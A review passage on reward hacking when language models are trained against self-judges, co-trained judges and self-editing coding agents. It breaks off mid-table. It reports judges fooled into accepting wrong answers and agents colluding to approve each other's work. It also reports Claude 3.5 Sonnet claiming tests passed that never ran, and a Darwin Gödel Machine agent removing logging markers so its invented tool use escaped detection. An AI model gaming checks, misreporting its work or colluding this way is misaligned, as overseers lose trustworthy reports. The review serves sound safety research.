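*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) measured how far a model's verdicts can differ from the truth. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset in a format that left it little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones for direct preference optimization (DPO).

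Zhou compared the model's final answers on separate test questions with the known solutions. Zhou kept this check hidden from the judge and did not use its results in training. During self-play, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

The model being trained was also the judge, so it might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, frozen judge score the new answers. On a smaller set of questions, that judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers still rose from 65 to 89 percent, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's pass rate was not inflated. The result is therefore mainly reward hacking, in which the model learned to exploit a weakness the judge already had.

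Other judges had the same weakness. Zhou combined judges from three model families (Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma) into an ensemble that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. In one run, it accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after self-play, up from 44 percent before. The average over three runs was 65 percent.

The blind spot that Zhou says the judges share explains only part of this. In the 55 percent run, the three judges separately accepted 91, 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would still have unanimously accepted 47 percent, so most of the failure came from how lenient each judge was. When Zhou made the ensemble's verdict the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent.

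The drift depends heavily on how often the model is right. If *a* is its accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the pass rate and the truth is

$$(1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

At an accuracy of 0.2 the gap can reach 0.8, but at 0.9 it can't exceed 0.1. When Zhou let the models reason at length, their accuracy started at 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. Gemma showed the inflation in three of five runs. The most extreme results come from a model that Zhou deliberately handicapped, so they are best read as a warning about training on problems that a model mostly gets wrong.

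### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy changes how the judge works. When told only to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2 percent, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing that answer, and the program accepts only an exact match. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. True accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented the hacking but didn't make the model better at mathematics.

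The remedy works because the judge could solve 93 percent of these problems, presumably since it didn't have to use the restrictive answer format. If it solves each problem independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its acceptance rate for wrong answers can't be higher than its own error rate of 7 percent.

Having the judge answer the problem itself before giving a verdict helps less when the judge is weaker. In a programming test where the judge picked the best of 16 candidate programs, writing its own program first cut the gap between its verdicts and the truth from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

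The majority problem can also return, because a model that solves the question independently of the answer it is judging can still make its usual errors. With the same probabilities as in the earlier example, the model would accept the wrong answer A 40 percent of the time and the correct answer B only 35 percent of the time.

### Known answers for one prompt in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got much better early results on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a solution and was then asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, staying close to the accuracy from training on correct answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using a judge that changed along with the model.

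With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions filled with repeated answers and empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". (*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes similar self-praise.) Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Zhou's formula limits the gap to 0.1 only while the model's accuracy stays at 90 percent or higher. Further training can lower accuracy and so allow a larger gap.

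Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training prompts, but withheld them from the model writing the solutions. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10 percent of the prompts and declined only slightly with answers to 1 percent.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives a persuasive wrong solution a 0.90 chance of being correct and a plain correct one 0.85. The wrong solution's advantage is ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057. On a prompt where the judge has the answer, the chances might be 0.001 and 0.99, which gives the wrong solution a disadvantage of 6.9. If the judge has the answers to 1 percent of prompts, then averaged over all prompts, persuasive wrong solutions lose 0.069 on these and gain 0.057 on the rest, so they score lower overall. If the reward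 were the probability itself, the judge would need about 5 percent of the answers.

The anchor also works only if the model cannot tell which prompts have known answers. Otherwise the model could learn to give correct answers to those prompts and merely persuasive answers to the rest.

Other researchers have mixed the two kinds of reward more directly. *TraPO* (2025) rewards correctness on labelled problems and self-consistency on unlabelled ones. With 10 percent of the labels, it performed nearly as well as full supervision. *DE-Venus* (2026) compares several self-rewarding methods, including majority voting and Co-rewarding, on difficult mathematics problems. The best method with 10 percent of the labels outperformed a model trained with all of them.

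Anchors therefore seem easy to supply, at least in mathematics. However, Rentschler and Roberts drew the known answers from the same dataset as the other problems, so their experiment doesn't show whether known answers to easy problems would keep a judge accurate on problems that nobody can yet solve.

### When exploration prevents collapse

Another approach is to stop the model from settling on one answer. In November 2026, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied exploration, by which they mean any term in the reward or loss that keeps the answers varied. In their simplest model, each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a pull of strength *c* draws the *n* possible answers towards equal probability. They found two boundaries:

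$$c_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad c_{\text{high}} = \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

Below the lower boundary, the model settles on the answer that was most likely at the start, and above the upper one, all answers become equally likely. Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

For three answers, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. If the starting probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for the third answer, a weak pull leads to A and a strong pull gives each answer a probability of one third. B, the correct answer, never overtakes A in this model, because a term that treats all answers alike preserves their order.

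A more practical method is a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient *c* times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a group of *G* samples typically contains *G* − 1 copies of the leading answer and one dissenter. A copy of the leading answer earns 1 + *c* ln(*G*/(*G* − 1)), and the dissenter earns *c* ln *G*. The dissenter earns more if

$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

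which is 0.514 for a group of eight. If developers add the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, they need a coefficient of about 1.4 to prevent collapse.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. The table gives percentages, with a bonus coefficient of 0.6 added before the division. The first column leaves out problems on which the model nearly always gave the same answer from the start.

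| Model | Problems collapsed onto one answer | Correct on a single try | At least one correct in 32 tries | Correct when a separate model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 35.4 | not given | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 66–79 | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote with bonus | 0–1.9 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

The bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it eliminated nearly all of the improvement on a single try. When a separate model chose the answer, the untrained model did best. On these problems, a good outside selector helped more than either kind of self-training.

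### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Self-rewarding can still work well without any labels. Zhang and colleagues reward the path to an answer as well as the answer. After each reasoning step, they measure which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps consistently favor its own final answer and start doing so early. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2 percent with this method and 51.8 percent when trained using GRPO with correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2 percent with the method, more than it did using GRPO with correct answers.

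Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offered a theoretical explanation in January 2026. In their model, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. They measure initial uncertainty by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response. After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, the chance that the model gives its most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

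$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here *c* is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely response, and γ is a lower bound on the difference between its log-probability and that of the next most likely response. Both bounds must hold for every prompt in every round. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the ideal updated model and that training finds the best fit to the data in each round. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially, so a model with very low initial confidence can still become confident.

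The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in the "optimal" response, by which Fu and colleagues mean the one the model itself gives the highest probability. That response may be wrong. If A, B and C were complete responses, the model would start with a confidence of 0.4 and a margin of ln(0.4/0.35), or 0.13. Both conditions hold at the start, and if they continue to hold, the theorem predicts collapse to near-certainty in the wrong answer. Experiments by He and colleagues gave much the same result. They trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a similar confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only three cases, twice for the better and once for the worse.

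The assumptions fail in other cases of collapse. The close races of Hwang and colleagues violate the margin condition, since the lead can shrink to zero and pass to the other answer. Shared weights undermine the assumption that each round finds the best fit. In a multiple-choice test by Hwang and Hwang, the answers to most questions collapsed onto the same letter, and the leading letter changed on some questions during training, so training did more than strengthen whichever letter initially led on each question.

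The theorem does not cover the collapses observed by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts, because the reward in those experiments was a verdict on the answer instead of the answer's probability. A wrong answer that was unlikely at first could still become common if the judge approved it, and the theorem does not limit how often the judge approves wrong answers.

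## Judges trained alongside the model they judge

Zhou's judge was frozen, so it could not learn from the wrong answers it mistook for correct ones. Co-training makes this possible by updating the judge during the same training process as the policy. The judges in this section have their own role, output head or weights.

### Why a fixed judge goes stale

Developers train a judge on outputs from the models they have at the time. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards the outputs the judge rates highest, which may look nothing like the judge's training data.

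In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compares a solution to a mathematics problem with the known answer. It was right 89 percent of the time on a standard test. They froze it and used its scores to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy fell sharply. The trained model scored 29.7 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, down from 54.6 percent before training. The judge gave wrong solutions high scores even though it had the correct answer, because a neural network still had to decide whether the two matched.

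A judge can also be badly matched to its policy even when the policy isn't exploiting it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that strict criteria may give a weak policy uniformly low scores early in training. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score.

### Two ways for the policy to affect its judge

Co-training usually repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions.
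2. The judge scores the answers, and the scores train the policy.
3. The developers turn some of these answers into labelled examples and train the judge on them.
4. The updated judge scores the next batch.

The policy affects its future reward through the data in step 3. If an outside source supplies the labels, the policy's answers determine which examples the judge trains on but not which labels are correct. If the labels also come from the policy or the judge, the judge can learn an error from them and apply it when scoring the next round.

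Shared weights open another route. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* and *R*(*y*) the judge's score for it. If both depend on the same weights θ, the expected reward changes in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\frac{\partial \pi(y)}{\partial\theta} + \sum_y \pi(y)\frac{\partial R(y)}{\partial\theta}$$

The first term makes highly rated answers more common, and the second raises the ratings of answers that are already common. Suppose 30 percent of answers are good, and the judge approves all of those and 20 percent of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.44. It rises to 0.60 if half the answers become good, or if the judge starts approving 43 percent of the bad ones. Training code that computes only the first term can still change the judge, because updating the policy also updates the judge.

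### Labels from known answers

In *Cooper*, the judge kept learning from labels that a rule-based program checked. The program compares final answers. On a test set, 96 percent of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it missed 37 percent of the correct solutions, often because of unusual formatting. Hong and colleagues therefore used the program only to supply training pairs. They took a policy solution that the program accepted, had another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and trained the judge to score the original higher.

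With the co-trained judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy averaged 58.0 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 29.2 percent with the frozen judge, which the policy could exploit. (The paper prints 38.9 for the frozen judge, which does not match its five scores.) But using the rule-based program directly as the reward gave 57.5 percent, so co-training added very little over a simple checker that the policy apparently could not exploit.

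The wrong solutions in the training pairs came from the rewriting model, so the judge never trained directly on the policy's successful tricks. Hong and colleagues attribute the stability to the judge adapting as the policy changed. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not test whether the updated judge rejected the outputs that had fooled the frozen judge.

*RL Tango* (2025) uses separate models for the policy and the judge, each with 7 billion parameters. The policy earns reward for a correct final answer, plus a smaller amount for each reasoning step that the judge marks correct. The judge earns reward when its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, so approving a wrong solution lowers its reward. After 200 steps, the policy averaged 46.1 percent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 37.0 percent when it trained on the answer key alone. On one of these sets,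 AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 10 to 20 percent, which is only three more problems out of 30.

The answer key doesn't cover individual steps, so the policy could in principle learn to write bad steps that the judge scores highly. The researchers limited this risk by reducing the weight of the judge's step scores from 0.1 to 0.001 during training. Their results therefore don't show how reliable the judge would be if its scores remained a large share of the reward.

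A different problem arose because most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, and the judge soon learned to label everything incorrect. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, that label is right 90 percent of the time. The researchers fixed this by weighting each example by one over the square root of the size of its group, correct or incorrect, which raises the ten correct solutions from 10 to 25 percent of the total weight. This was instability rather than hijacking, because the policy gained no reward by damaging its judge.

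On a small word puzzle, the policy did best with a judge trained alongside it, and worse with a frozen judge than with none. The frozen judge was an untrained model that often misjudged individual steps, so the test mainly shows that a bad judge should not be left frozen.

### Proof checking and automatic labels

A mathematical proof has no final answer that a program can simply compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a judge to predict the scores. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the judge's, the judge earned

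$$1 - |s' - s|$$

A judge could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that didn't exist. A second judge, also trained on expert scores, therefore checked whether the reported flaws were real, and the first judge's reward was multiplied by the second judge's score. The measured quality of the first judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the measurements came from the second judge, whose scores were also part of the reward.

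Similarly, when the policy was asked to write a proof and assess it, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76 percent of the reward on the proof's quality and 24 percent on the accuracy of the self-assessment. Under this rule, a policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0 if it rates the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it accurately identifies the flaws.

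As the proofs improved, experts took longer to label them. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with many runs of the judges themselves. A proof got a low score if enough runs reported flaws that the second check confirmed, and a perfect score if no run found a genuine flaw.

Running the judge repeatedly helps catch flaws that it sometimes misses. If each run has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent runs will all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the judge never recognizes a kind of flaw, every run will miss it, and the next judge will learn from the false label to accept it. The policy and judge also passed weights to each other between rounds, so a blind spot in one could carry over to the other.

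Shao and colleagues checked samples of the automatic labels and found good agreement with expert judgment. Experts also graded the final proofs, crediting the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These grades are good evidence that the loop mostly rewarded correct proofs. Shao and colleagues did not run a comparison with a fixed judge, so it is unknown how much retraining the judge contributed.

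### Later answers as the standard

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, use no outside labels. One model, Qwen3-8B, writes answers and also writes a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each question. A smaller frozen model applies the rubric. To train the rubric writer, they pair a current answer with one from an earlier stage of training, assume the current answer is better, and reward rubrics that lead the frozen model to score it higher.

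This assumption could lead a rubric to reward a useless habit. Suppose 10 percent of earlier answers and 20 percent of later ones open by praising the question. If earlier and later answers are paired at random, only the later answer contains praise in 18 percent of pairs, and only the earlier one in 8 percent. A rubric that rewards praise therefore scores later answers higher on average. The policy then earns reward for praising more, so the next comparison favours praise too. The habit would gain undeserved credit through the data, even though the model that applies the rubric never changes.

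In another of the training pairs, the answer written with a rubric in view counts as better than the one written without it. This is circular in a different way, because even if the rubrics reward something easy and pointless, answers that follow them will still tend to score higher on similar rubrics.

Li and colleagues' results show no obvious damage of this kind. After 500 policy updates, the model averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5 percent when it trained on rubrics from an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B. It averaged only 59.7 percent when it trained with a fixed reward model, even though that reward model was very good at choosing the better answer on a standard test for judges. Many of the benchmarks have known answers, so they would reveal a decline in mathematical ability more readily than a growing preference for flattery.

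*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar method for longer. The share of questions on which every answer received the same reward stayed between 27 and 32 percent until step 800, then rose to 44 percent by step 1,000. The rubrics were still changing, but they gave the policy less and less training signal. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

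RACE trains the rubric writer only when many answers receive high and nearly identical scores. It beat the best fixed-schedule method on all eight tasks tested. However, it relies on the old rubric to decide which answer in each training pair is better, so it can reward a new rubric for reinforcing the old one's mistakes and penalize it for correcting them. If the old rubric gave a wrong answer 0.81 and a correct one 0.80, a new rubric that widens the gap to 0.05 receives the full reward of 1, while one that scores the correct answer 0.05 higher receives −1.

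### When the judge learns to say yes

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that shares its weights with the model it judges. The model, Command R7B, responded to instructions such as using exactly three bullet points, then judged its own response against a checklist. A rule-based program measured whether responses actually followed the instructions but played no part in training. Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every item whether or not the response satisfies it.

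They added three safeguards. First, the model also trained as a judge on examples with known labels. Second, it trained on its own recent responses, which the judge labelled by voting repeatedly, provided the votes were lopsided enough. Third, a penalty discouraged "yes" votes on responses that had failed part of the checklist. With all three safeguards and eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps. Without the recent responses, the best result was 75.6 percent, so the fixed set of known labels was useful but did not cover everything the model was currently writing.

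### A theorem in favour of shared weights

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argued that sharing weights leaves less room for reward hacking. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B in three roles, which share about 95 percent of the weights. Each role also has its own small head. The actor translates a planning problem from English into a formal language, and a conventional solver looks for a plan. The judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and its score can add as much as 0.3 to the actor's reward. The editor repairs translations that fail.

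The solver reliably checks the formal problem, but not whether that problem matches the task. If the task is to stack five blocks and the actor writes a goal with only two, the solver may solve the wrong problem.

The theorem considers a small change of fixed size to the weights. It defines room for hacking as the most that such a change can raise the actor's reward beyond what better translations would explain. If a separate actor has *P* weights and the actor's head in the shared design has *h*, then

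$$\text{room}_{\text{separate}} \approx \sigma\sqrt{P}, \qquad \text{room}_{\text{shared}} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

where σ measures the typical strength of the pull towards hacking. A head here has about 1.7 percent of the model's weights, so sharing would reduce the room by a factor of nearly 8.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The pull towards hacking must be random and equally strong in every direction, whereas real shortcuts probably have structure. Training the judge and editor must also constrain every direction in the shared weights. This assumption covers all possible examples, not just those in one run, but the actual training could have constrained only a tiny fraction of the directions. Each example constrains at most one direction per role, and the main run used about 12,000 solver calls for a model with 7 billion weights. If half of those directions were unconstrained,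 the room for hacking would be 70 percent of that in separate models.

The theorem's most serious limitation is that it covers hacks that bypass the judge but puts no limit on hacks that corrupt it. For separate models, it counts every change to the actor, but for the shared model, it counts only changes that leave the judge and editor unaffected. This definition excludes any change that makes the actor write easier goals and the judge approve them, which is the kind of change that ruined Dash and colleagues' model.

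The full system did well in the experiments. The table gives averages over four planning domains, in percent:

| Training | Solver finds a plan | Translation is also faithful | Unfaithful share of solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver reward only | 39.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 |
| Actor and editor, no judge | 44.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| Actor, judge and editor | 70.8 | 66.3 | 6.4 |

We learn much less from the comparison with three separate models. They solved 0 percent of the problems in the one domain tested, and Zhang, Mao and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem. But a model that was hacking the solver would succeed often with unfaithful translations, so a score of 0 percent means these models failed to learn. The ablations are hard to reconcile too, since the system without a judge solves nothing in that domain in one test and produces 13 percent faithful solutions in another.

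The judge gave an average score of 0.76 to faithful translations and 0.48 to unfaithful ones that the solver accepted. Its task was to predict whether the solver would accept a translation, and a perfect predictor would give both groups a score of 1. The judge was useful partly because its predictions were imperfect, so more training could make it worse at detecting unfaithful translations.

### A second view of the question

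Majority-vote training can collapse because the current policy supplies both the answers and the label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, put some distance between them. In one version, the model answers a question and a rephrased copy, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In another, the labels come from a teacher, a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights:

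$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha\,\text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{policy}$$

If α is 0.99, then after 100 steps the teacher has absorbed about 63 percent of a lasting change in the policy. The researchers raise α during training, so the teacher follows the policy more and more slowly.

These are results in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the MATH dataset:

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
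|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Current policy's majority answer | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Majority answer to the rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher's majority answer | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

The differences between the self-supplied labels are modest, and both versions of Co-rewarding did slightly worse than ordinary voting on AIME. Their clearer advantage was stability, as both kept improving or held steady, while training on the policy's own agreement or confidence often collapsed.

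Neither method supplies correct answers to check against. Rephrasing a question can expose an error that depends on the wording, but a policy that answers "0" to everything will give the same answer to both wordings. The teacher delays the feedback from a bad change, but eventually picks up the change if it lasts. The delay can still help if training stops in time. But even He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote settings eventually collapsed, so a stable run is weak evidence that a longer one would stay stable.

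### When to let the judge move

Dash and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison of fixed and co-trained judges on the same task:

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Shared weights, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
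| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2 |

Training lengths differed, so small gaps are hard to interpret, but the large ones are informative. Co-training with known labels did better than freezing a judge no stronger than the policy. A stronger frozen judge did better still, and an exact checker did best. Developers who have a stronger judge or an exact checker have little reason to accept the risks of co-training, unless the policy learns to exploit the fixed judge, as it did in *Cooper*.

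A judge's incentives matter as much as its ability. Leniency lowers the reward of a judge trained to match an answer key, but it can raise the reward of a judge that shares in the policy's reward, or of two agents that check each other. *PROVE* (2026) studied such pairs of agents and used reinforcement learning to reduce collusion between them. Only one collusive episode remained in its evaluation after training. Before that episode, one agent had rejected its partner's work for seven episodes and had nearly always been told that this was wrong. It then decided to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and both agents were rejecting again an episode later. Neither agent was a co-trained judge, and the change carried over between episodes through the agents' notes rather than through new weights. But a training process that rewarded mutual approval would reinforce the same bargain,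 and it could do so without either model stating it.

Developers can't tell from a rising reward whether co-training is working, because the judge's standard may have changed. Hong and colleagues found that their judge's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a point of 89.7 percent. This rules out a general decline in accuracy but not an exploit, since the policy exploited the frozen judge, which had scored 89.4 percent on the same test. To detect an exploit, developers need fresh, independent labels for the current policy's outputs.

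## Self-rewriting coding agents and reports from large training runs

While a co-trained judge changes through updates to its weights, a coding agent can change more directly by editing the program that runs it. A coding agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and keeps the logs. When the agent edits this program, it may also change code that its evaluation depends on.

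### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on coding problems. They started with one simple agent, which could run commands and edit files. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
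2. A fixed prompt asks a language model to study the parent's test logs and propose one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests this child on coding problems.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive keeps weak agents too, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

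After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language models' weights never changed, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

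The SWE-bench scores alone don't prove that the agents became better programmers, because an agent could have written solutions to known problems into its child's code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt from step 2, which includes the official tests for a problem the parent has just attempted, though an agent can't see these tests while it solves a problem. The prompt tells the agent to make general improvements, and other results suggest that the improvements were mostly general. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the original code scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved code 59.5.

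### The agent that removed the markers

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind these agents, sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for another 150 iterations to see whether it could fix this. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench problems and could earn 2 points on each. It earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

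To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the model imitated a tool call in plain text, it would copy the markers too, so the checking functions searched the text for them. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them.

One agent, node 114, reached a perfect average of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had replaced the markers with a log entry in a different format. The agent still made up tool use, but the checking functions could no longer detect it.

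Another agent, node 96, scored 1.67, or 5 of the 6 available points, without this trick. Its ancestors had first improved the logs to make invented calls easier to spot, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a call from the output if no tool had run. Deleting the text doesn't stop the model from inventing calls, but it keeps readers of the output from seeing false reports. This partial solution still scored lower than the fake one.

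The agents could not edit the checking functions, but those functions relied on markers that the agents' own code produced. The markers were protected only by an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Node 114 earned its score by removing true entries from the record, which was credit hijacking as well as reward hacking. H59 corrupted the record in Eurisko in a similar way, by adding false entries.

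The researchers report that the agents hacked this way more often when they could see the checking functions, but they give no counts. Hiding the functions seems to help, although node 114 shows that it isn't enough. Telling the agents to leave the markers alone may even have drawn attention to them.

It is also unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which is an ordinary reason to edit a log. Selection by score would favour the change whatever the reason.

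### Credit for descendants

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how agents are selected to reproduce.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that a good programmer isn't always a good ancestor. Their system rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants:

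$$\text{rating} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and its descendants}}$$

Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A scores higher on its own tests, but its rating, which includes its descendants' results, is 30 percent and B's is 60 percent, so the system is more likely to choose B as a parent.

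On 60 SWE-bench problems, this rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the best result among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, they were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41. The new method's best agent solved 34 of the 60 problems and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 32, a difference that could easily be chance, but the new method needed less than half the computing time.

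Pooling also spreads unearned credit. If A didn't cheat but had a child that faked 20 passes in 20 tests, A's rating would rise from 30 to 50 percent. The system would then create more of A's children, whether or not they inherited the trick.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect version of their rating would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on earlier events. An agent that tampered with the test environment would break this assumption, so the theorem gives no protection against tampering. In their experiments, agents could edit their prompts, tools and control logic, while the tasks, scoring and rating formula stayed fixed.

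### Hyperagents and the choice of parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement prompt was fixed and written for coding. In *Hyperagents*, an agent can also edit the procedure that proposes and makes changes, which let the system improve at tasks other than coding. Its median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 71 percent on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, although the initial score was 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

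Agents also learned to keep notes on which changes had worked. In one run, a change made the paper reviewer accept 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. The agent recorded that it had over-corrected, then tightened the reviewing criteria. The evaluator compared each answer with the conference's real decision; a judge without those decisions to check against could have rewarded the leniency.

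An agent can edit these notes, so it could mislead its descendants about what had worked. It could not directly raise its own chance of becoming a parent that way, because the system uses the evaluator's scores. If α is an agent's score, *m* the average of the three highest scores and *n* the number of the agent's working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-m)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

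Under this formula, an agent could raise its chance of becoming the next parent by faking its score. Suppose the archive has three agents that score 0.5 and one that scores 0.3, and none has children. The weakest has a 7 percent chance of being chosen, and each of the others has 31 percent. If the weakest agent faked a score of 0.7, its chance would rise to 44 percent and theirs would fall to 19. Having a child would lower its chance again, but a child that inherited the trick would have no children at first, so its own chance would not yet be reduced.

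In a separate experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents change how the system chooses parents. The rule started as random choice, and the system used the newest agent's version. The average test score on two types of task was 0.49 with the agents' rules, 0.43 with random choice and 0.53 with the researchers' formula. With only five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant.

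This experiment gave agents a way to favour themselves. One of the rules they wrote included a bonus for recent agents, and the agent applying the rule was always the most recent. Such bonuses are common in search methods, so the rule was probably not written for that purpose. But if an agent's rule always chose the newest agent, it would choose itself, its child would become the newest and do the same, and no other line of descent would be chosen again, however good its scores. The researchers tested a system that always modified its latest agent, and its median score on paper review was 0. They report no such takeover in the runs with editable rules.

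The table compares what agents could change in each case.

| System | Agents could change | Agents could not change |
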